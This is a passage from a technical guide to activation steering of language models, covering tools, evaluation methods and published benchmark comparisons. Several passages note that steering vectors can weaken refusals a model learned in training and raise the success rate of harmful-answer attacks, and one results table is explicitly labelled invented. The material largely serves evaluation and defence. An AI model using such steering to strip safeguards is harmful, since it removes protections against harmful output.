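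The request was still open in May 2026, so users should expect to restart the server for every new scale. This takes seconds for a 4.9 GB file on a fast disk, and a script can go through a list of scales unattended. Restarting is more of a nuisance for someone who wants to adjust the scale with a slider in a chat window. Running a steered and an unsteered server side by side would avoid the restarts, but they use 6.6 GB each and don't fit together on a 12 GB card. The limit applies to the server program, but llama.cpp's programming interface can apply a new control vector to a model already in memory, so programmers can change the scale between prompts in their own programs.

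### DwarfStar

DwarfStar, or ds4, is antirez's engine for DeepSeek v4 Flash, and it has steering built in. It is made for Macs with at least 96 GB of memory, though it can stream parts of the model from disk on Macs with less. It also runs on some NVIDIA and AMD systems, but a 12 GB card is not enough. It doesn't load arbitrary GGUF files. It also supports the GLM 5.2 model family, but without steering.

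DS4's *Directional Steering* uses the removal formula rather than addition. A steering file holds one direction of length 1 for each of the model's 43 layers. The engine can edit the MLP output (ds4 calls the MLP the FFN), the attention output, or both, before adding them to the residual stream. The guide recommends starting with the MLP output and calls steering the attention output more fragile.

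The bundled example happens to be the user's own problem. It has 100 pairs of prompts that ask for the same information tersely and in detail. A script records the activations in the engine itself, averages terse minus wordy, and scales the result to length 1. This command then asks for a terse answer:

```
./ds4 -m ds4flash.gguf -p "Where did this composer study?" \
  --dir-steering-ffn -1 \
  --dir-steering-file dir-steering/out/verbosity.f32 \
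  --temp 0 --nothink
```

The sign of the scale is easy to get wrong. The formula subtracts, so a positive scale removes terseness and a negative one amplifies it. If the user provides the vector file but no scale, ds4 applies a scale of 1 to the MLP output, which tends to make answers longer.

The guide reports these results, with the engine always picking the most likely token:

| Prompt | Scale | Words in the answer |
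|---|---|---|
| Explain why databases use indexes. | −1 | 67 |
| | 0 | 136 |
| | 1 | 140 |
| What does DNS do? | 0 | 44 |
| | 2 | 171 |

The terse setting halved the length of the first answer, while removing the direction at a scale of 1 hardly changed it. But the longer answers may have been cut off, because the guide's sample commands limit answers to between 160 and 220 tokens. An English word takes about 1.3 tokens on average, so 140 words is roughly 180 tokens and 171 words is roughly 220. Without a limit, the differences might be larger. Two prompts are also too few to tell how reliable the effect is.

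DS4 includes a script that runs a fixed set of prompts at several scales. The suggested values are between −1 and 2. At −2 or −3, some answers collapsed into repetition. In the formula, a scale of −1 doubles the terse component at every layer and −3 quadruples it, which may explain the repetition. Answers that ignore the prompt or lose factual content are also signs that the steering is too strong.

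The developer says that ds4 can now restrict steering to certain times, such as after the model finishes reasoning or outside tool calls. The steering guide describes only the file and the two scales, but users can look for the timing options with `./ds4 --help`. These options could matter a lot for a vector that makes the model terse. If the vector acted during reasoning, the model might skip steps it needs to get the answer right, and in a tool call it might leave out a required field.

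DwarfStar also suggests other uses, such as making a car rental company's chatbot less likely to answer programming questions. According to DS4, the method works best for broad styles, topics and behaviours that appear consistently in the examples. Goedecke doubts anyone will find a vector for something as complex as intelligence or knowledge of a particular codebase. Goedecke also notes that steering can weaken refusals that a model learned in training, which prompts often can't do.

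### Libraries for Python and vLLM

repeng is a small Python library that builds control vectors with Transformers and can save them in llama.cpp's format:

```python
from repeng import ControlModel, ControlVector, DatasetEntry

tok.pad_token = tok.eos_token
cm = ControlModel(model, list(range(10, 28)))
pairs = [DatasetEntry(positive=p, negative=n)
         for p, n in zip(terse_prompts, wordy_prompts)]
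vector = ControlVector.train(cm, tok, pairs)
vector.export_gguf("terse-repeng.gguf")

cm.set_control(vector, 0.8)
out = cm.generate(**inputs, max_new_tokens=200)
cm.reset()
```

The two lists hold prompts with the template already applied. repeng records activations at the last token of each prompt and uses PCA by default, then corrects the sign by checking which side of each pair scores higher. It lets users add and subtract vectors like numbers. A user can try different strengths in Python by changing one line, then move the finished vector to llama.cpp. The scale will need adjusting in llama.cpp, and the direction may fit the quantised file slightly less well.

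In vLLM, the steering worker in IBM's vLLM Hook can apply the vector. Ko and Chen provide an example, as both a notebook and a script, that steers a model to follow instructions more closely. vLLM-Lens also lets you steer only some of the requests in a shared batch.

EasySteer is a larger framework, also built on vLLM. It supports several ways of making a vector, including training one instead of averaging activations, and comes with vectors for common purposes. It can also limit steering to chosen tokens or positions and combine several vectors in one run. The user doesn't need all of this for one length setting, but it would save work for someone comparing methods on thousands of prompts.

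The vector can also come from a sparse autoencoder instead of paired prompts. Each of the autoencoder's features has a direction in the decoder, and adding that direction to the residual stream strengthens the feature. If an autoencoder for the user's model has a feature for brief replies, she can use that feature's direction as $v$ in the hook above, at the layer the autoencoder was trained on. She doesn't have to write pairs, but the feature's label may be wrong, so the feature needs the same test on real answers as a vector she built herself.

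## Testing whether steering worked

The server now gives shorter answers when the user loads `terse.gguf`, but that doesn't yet show that the vector controls terseness. Steering strongly in almost any direction can shorten answers by damaging the model, and a sentence in the system prompt might have worked just as well. She can test both possibilities with 200 questions whose answers she knows.

### A test for the terse vector

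The 200 questions should not include any she used to build the vector. She chooses a strength with the first hundred and confirms the choice with the second. For the rest of the set-up, she can copy the steering test in *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026). The engine always picks the most likely token, so only the vector can change an answer. The test also includes a run at strength zero. If that run doesn't reproduce the unsteered model's answers, something other than the vector differs between the two set-ups.

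For each setting she records four numbers. The trait is easy to measure as the median number of words per answer. For accuracy, she should check which city the answer settles on, because searching for the right city anywhere in the text would favour long answers, which mention more cities. A judge model can rate fluency from 0 to 2. Perplexity under the unsteered model is a substitute that takes less compute, but loops score well on it because they are very predictable. She therefore has to measure repetition separately, for example as the share of four-word sequences that already occurred earlier in the same answer.

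She needs two comparisons besides the unsteered model. One is the instruction "Answer in one sentence" with no vector. The other is a random vector of equal length, which this script makes from her file:

```python
import numpy as np
from gguf import GGUFReader, GGUFWriter

tensors = GGUFReader("terse.gguf").tensors
r = np.random.default_rng(0).standard_normal(tensors[0].data.size)
r /= np.linalg.norm(r)

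out = GGUFWriter("random.gguf", "controlvector")
for t in tensors:
    size = np.linalg.norm(t.data)
    out.add_tensor(t.name, (r * size).astype(np.float32))
out.write_header_to_file()
out.write_kv_data_to_file()
out.write_tensors_to_file()
out.close()
```

The script uses the same random direction at every layer. If it drew a new one for each of the 18 layers from 10 to 27, the pushes would partly cancel, and their sum would be only about 4.2 times (the square root of 18) as long as a single push. The terse vectors at neighbouring layers probably resemble one another, so their sum could be much longer. A few seeds are better than one because a single random direction can change the output's length by chance.

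These results for the first hundred questions are invented, to show how to read such a test:

| Setting | Median words | Correct answers | Fluency (0–2) | Answers that loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terse vector at 0 | 118 | 70 | 1.98 | 0 |
| Terse vector at 0.4 | 90 | 71 | 1.97 | 0 |
| Terse vector at 0.8 | 47 | 69 | 1.95 | 0 |
| Terse vector at 1.2 | 26 | 61 | 1.72 | 5 |
| Terse vector at 1.6 | 14 | 37 | 1.08 | 28 |
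| Random vector at 0.8 | 115 | 70 | 1.97 | 0 |
| "Answer in one sentence" | 22 | 70 | 1.98 | 0 |

She should write down her rule before she sees the numbers. If the rule is "the strongest setting that loses at most two correct answers and causes no loops", she picks 0.8. Raising the setting to 1.2 would save another 21 words per answer but lose eight more correct answers.

Drechsel and Herbold used a stricter rule of the same kind. They measured the model's $\mathrm{NLL}$ on text (the average negative logarithm of the probability it gives to each actual next token) and only allowed strengths that kept $1/(1+\mathrm{NLL})$ at 99% or more of its unsteered value. From these, they chose the strength with the largest effect. For a model with an unsteered NLL of 2.0, the limit is about 2.03, a 3% rise in perplexity.

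Then she runs the second hundred questions, at 0.8 only. Suppose steering turns four right answers wrong and three wrong answers right, for a net loss of one point. Seven answers changed, so the standard error of the difference is about $\sqrt{7}/100$, or 2.6 points, and the one-sided 95% limit on the loss is

$$1 + 1.645 \times 2.6 \approx 5.3 \text{ points}$$

She can rule out a ten-point loss but not a four-point loss. Halving the margin of error would take four times as many questions.

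In this invented case, the prompt works better than the vector because it produces shorter answers with no loss of accuracy. She might still prefer the vector if the model follows the instruction less in long conversations, but to check that she has to test both on the tenth turn of a conversation rather than the first.

### Sham runs and matched disturbance

A random vector is a weak control if it matches the steering vector only in length. Ferrara, whose protocol tested whether models notice changes to their own activations, points out that a random direction mostly misses the directions the model uses. It therefore disturbs the model less than a meaningful vector of the same length, which makes the meaningful vector look more special than it is.

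His remedy is to adjust the random vector's strength until it shifts the model's next-token probabilities as far as the intervention does. The user can measure this shift in Python by running the unsteered answers through the model with the steering hook on and off, then taking the average total variation distance between the two sets of probabilities. If the terse vector gives 0.12 and the random one 0.03, she increases the random vector's strength until it also gives 0.12. If the random vector now shortens answers too, at least part of the effect comes from disturbing the model.

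Matching is harder than it sounds. Ferrara achieved it for one of his eight models, overshot for a second, and used random directions of length 1 for the other six.

Ferrara also did sham runs, in which he put the same questions to models he had not altered, because a model that always answers "yes, something changed" would otherwise appear to detect every change. The user doesn't need sham runs for word counts, but she does for any trait that a judge model scores. If she steers for politeness, she should mix steered and unsteered answers and hide from the judge which is which. The baseline is the rate at which the judge rates unsteered answers "polite".

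Ferrara also tested a model fine-tuned to report such changes, which should succeed if the test works. It classified all 100 altered runs and all 100 sham runs correctly, so the other models' failure wasn't due to a fault in the test. The one-sentence instruction can serve as the same check in the user's test. If it doesn't change her measure of the trait, the measure is probably faulty.

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a tougher random control, a difference vector built in the usual way from training examples with shuffled labels. To copy this, the user swaps the two prompts in a random half of her pairs. The terse direction cancels out of the average, leaving ordinary variation between questions. The resulting vector is short, so she has to scale it up to the length of the real one at each layer.

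### Questions on which steering backfires

When the median answer is 47 words long, a dozen answers may still have gotten longer. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) were the first to measure this at scale, in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They tested two models that are now old, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B, on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, with each set about one trait. For every question, they subtracted the other answer's logit from that of the answer showing the trait, at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, and fitted a straight line to the differences. The slope of that line is the question's steerability.

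Suppose one question gives differences of −2, 0.5 and 3 at strengths of −1, 0 and 1, while another gives 1, 0.5 and 0. The slopes are 2.5 and −0.5, and their average of 1.0 suggests that steering worked, even though it had the opposite of the intended effect on the second question. On several of the 40 datasets, almost half of the questions had a negative slope.

The answer format was part of the cause. Some vectors worked better when the desired answer was "Yes" rather than "No", or option B rather than A, although Tan and colleagues had balanced these answers in the training data. Vectors that worked in the original setting usually kept working when the system prompt changed, though less well on average.

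Those tests concern single-token answers, so they don't predict how often a length vector backfires. They are still a good reason to check each question separately, by counting how many of the user's hundred answers got longer and reading a few of those. Desai and colleagues report an average slope of 0.702 across datasets for the newer models Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, but an average can't show how many questions the effect reversed on.

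If too many answers get longer, she may want to rewrite her pairs. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compares seven ways of writing the training prompts, for example with and without an instruction or worked examples, and tests all the resulting vectors on the same prompt format. If she also keeps her test questions fixed, she can attribute any improvement to the new pairs.

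### Prompting against steering

Goedecke argued in May 2026 that prompting is better than steering for most basic uses. Prompt tokens also change the activations, and a user can control those changes precisely through her choice of words, so there is little point in building a vector for verbosity when she could ask for a shorter or longer answer. In a later note, he reports that antirez and other readers replied that steering can change trained behaviour that prompts can't, especially refusals. Antirez also argued that steering does less damage than editing the weights, because the engine can limit it to when it is needed.

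For traits that a prompt can request, the main evidence comes from Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*. They took 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and tried to make two Gemma 2 models (with 2 and 9 billion parameters) work each concept into answers to unrelated instructions. A judge model rated every answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept ($C$), for relevance to the instruction ($I$) and for fluency ($F$), and they combined the ratings as a harmonic mean:

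$$\frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any of them makes the whole score zero. An answer that talks about the bridge and ignores the question therefore earns nothing. For each concept and vector, they tried 14 strengths on half of the instructions and scored the best one on the other half. They also measured how well each method detects the concept in a text. These are the averages over two layers of each model:

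| Method | Steering (0–2) | Detection (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT, a trained change to the activations | 0.741 | not tested |
| Full fine-tuning (smaller model only) | 0.676 | not tested |
| LoRA adapter | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained for both tasks | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference of averages | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
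| Autoencoder feature, chosen by detection | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Direction of a linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

The prompt's lead was larger on the larger model, where the prompt scored about 1.07. The plain difference vector, which the user built, reached barely a quarter of the prompt's average score. Her method has one advantage over that of Wu and colleagues. She compares two versions of the same prompt, while they compared texts on different instructions, so their vectors also contained differences of topic. Their task, mentioning a bridge, also differs from hers, which is being brief.

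Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) found in *Steering LLMs?* that autoencoder features score close to LoRA on the same benchmark if examples are used to select and label them. This is a large improvement for autoencoders, but LoRA itself had scored well below prompting.

*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) treats a prompt as a kind of steering and records how the prompt changes the activations. The prompt pushes some tokens much harder than others, whereas a standard vector pushes all of them equally. A small trained model imitates this by setting the steering strength for each token based on its activation. The method compares favourably with prompting on AxBench, but prompting remains better on IFEval, which has more complex instructions. *Controlling Large Language Models Through Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had already adjusted the strength and the layers for each prompt,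 and also reported better control than earlier methods.

Yang and colleagues then asked what such gains cost. In October 2026 they compared 23 methods on the same two Gemma models, with eleven measures of side effects, including knowledge, mathematics, social bias and refusals. The method from *Steer Like the LLM*, in the version that acts on all layers, did beat prompting on AxBench's own score. But no steering method on either model expressed the concept more strongly than the prompt without also causing more side effects on average. These are some of their results for English prompts on the smaller model, as changes from the unsteered model on scales of 0 to 2:

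| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.957 | 0.111 | 0.014 |
| Fixed prompt | 0.765 | 0.304 | 0.019 |
| LoRA adapter | 1.078 | 0.304 | 0.028 |
| Strength chosen per token, all layers | 1.312 | 0.484 | 0.068 |
| Difference of averages | 0.314 | 0.265 | 0.260 |

Yang and colleagues used true pairs, with two answers to the same instruction, so pairing alone isn't enough to make the difference vector work well. Steering at layer 20, as they did in both models, may have hurt its performance. In AxBench, the difference vector scored 0.297 at layer 10 of the smaller model and 0.178 at layer 20.

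With prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, the difference vector's gain stayed at 0.31, but its losses of relevance and fluency more than doubled, to 0.61 and 0.58. A user who builds a vector from one kind of question and then asks another kind could also find that the trait still appears but the quality drops. Her test questions should therefore be like the ones she actually asks.

The evidence favours Goedecke on terseness. It has little bearing on antirez's case, because both benchmarks mostly test concepts that a prompt can ask for. A model trained to refuse a request will usually refuse it regardless of the system prompt, so prompting is not a strong alternative to steering in that case.

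His claim about damage is partly a matter of algebra. If a weight matrix $W$ turns an input $x$ into an output $y$, then removing the direction $\hat{v}$ from the matrix has the same effect as removing it from the output:

$$(W - s\,\hat{v}\hat{v}^\top W)\,x = y - s\,(\hat{v}\cdot y)\,\hat{v}$$

Editing the weights and steering at run time damage the model equally, apart from rounding, when both are applied at the same strength, in the same places and all the time. Steering at run time can do less damage only because the user can lower $s$ or switch it off for most of the conversation. She can measure how much damage this avoids with the plan above, by running the accuracy questions with steering always on and with steering on only when she needs it.

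### Why a good detector can steer badly

In AxBench, the linear probe was almost as good as the best method at detecting concepts but one of the worst at steering the model to produce them. Choosing autoencoder features by how well they detect a concept raised their detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered their steering score.

To see how this can happen, suppose an activation has only two numbers. The first records whether the prompt asked for brevity, and later layers use the second to determine when the answer ends. Between terse and wordy prompts, the first number differs by 3 on average and the second by 1, with the same spread, so the first is the better detector. The difference vector is (3, 1). A push of length 1 along it changes the second number by only 0.32, while the same push along (0, 1) changes it by 1. To shorten answers by the same amount with the difference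 vector, the user would need about three times the strength, and most of that push would change the first number, which doesn't affect length but may affect something else.

A gradient finds the second direction, because it measures how the output changes when the activation changes. Drechsel and Herbold built vectors from such gradients in September 2026. For each text with two possible next words, such as "he" and "she", they computed how the model's error on each word depends on the activation just before it. They then subtracted one gradient from the other and averaged the differences over many texts. The user can add the resulting vector like any other. Under the same limit on damage, it changed the model's predictions about twice as much as an ordinary difference vector, but the ordinary vector was better at detection. Most of the gradient vector's advantage disappeared when they used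 all layers at once instead of selecting one.

Timing explains only some of the gap. In this set-up, an ordinary difference vector comes from activations recorded at the word "he" or "she" itself, but steering has to act before the model writes the word. Selecting autoencoder features from the earlier position instead raised their average effect only from 0.050 to 0.075, still far below that of the gradient methods.

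The tests of gradient-based vectors measured the probability of a single next word, so nobody yet knows whether gradients would also make a better vector for controlling length. Trying it requires Python and enough memory to compute gradients through the model, because llama.cpp's vector generator only compares activations.

### Side effects on refusals and on the alarm

A vector for one trait can also change traits that seem unrelated. *SteeringSafety* (2025) tested five steering methods on three model families, using 18 datasets on subjects such as bias, refusals and invented facts. Steering against invented facts shifted the political views some models expressed, in different directions for different models. Performance on social behaviours fell the most, by up to 76%. The results depended so much on the combination of model and method that a vector's safety results on one model are little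 help in predicting its effects on another.

Refusals are worth testing separately, even for a harmless vector. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that difference vectors regularly changed the success rate of attacks that try to trick a model into harmful answers, with larger changes in larger models. The same vectors also made models refuse more harmless requests. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) reports that on Qwen2.5-7B such attacks succeeded more often with steering, for every type of attack and every steered behaviour it covers.

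The likely cause is that the vector overlaps with the direction that governs refusal. The user can estimate that direction, $\hat{r}$, as the average activation for requests the model refuses minus the average for ordinary ones, scaled to length 1. She can then remove it from her vector with the same formula used on activations, at $s = 1$. If the cosine between the vector and $\hat{r}$ is −0.2, the new vector keeps 98% of its length, so it should shorten answers nearly as well. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* reports that this repairs only some of the damage. The later paper concludes that a single known direction doesn't capture everything that weakens safety, but also finds that one can separate the harmful part of a vector from the useful part.

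A home user can test the model with and without the steering vector on 50 requests it should refuse and 50 harmless ones that sound alarming, then count the refusals in each group. Even if the steered model refuses all 50 requests in the first group, it could still fail to refuse as many as 6% of such requests.

She also has an alarm for wrong answers, and steering interferes with it directly. If she adds $a\,v$ at the layer where the probe reads, every score changes by the same amount:

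$$w \cdot (h + a\,v) + b = (w \cdot h + b) + a\,(w \cdot v)$$

Such a shift keeps the ranking but makes the old threshold wrong, as in Varshney's constructed data. If she also steers at several earlier layers, the layers in between alter the shift, so it is no longer constant. She should therefore reset the threshold using answers generated with the vector switched on.
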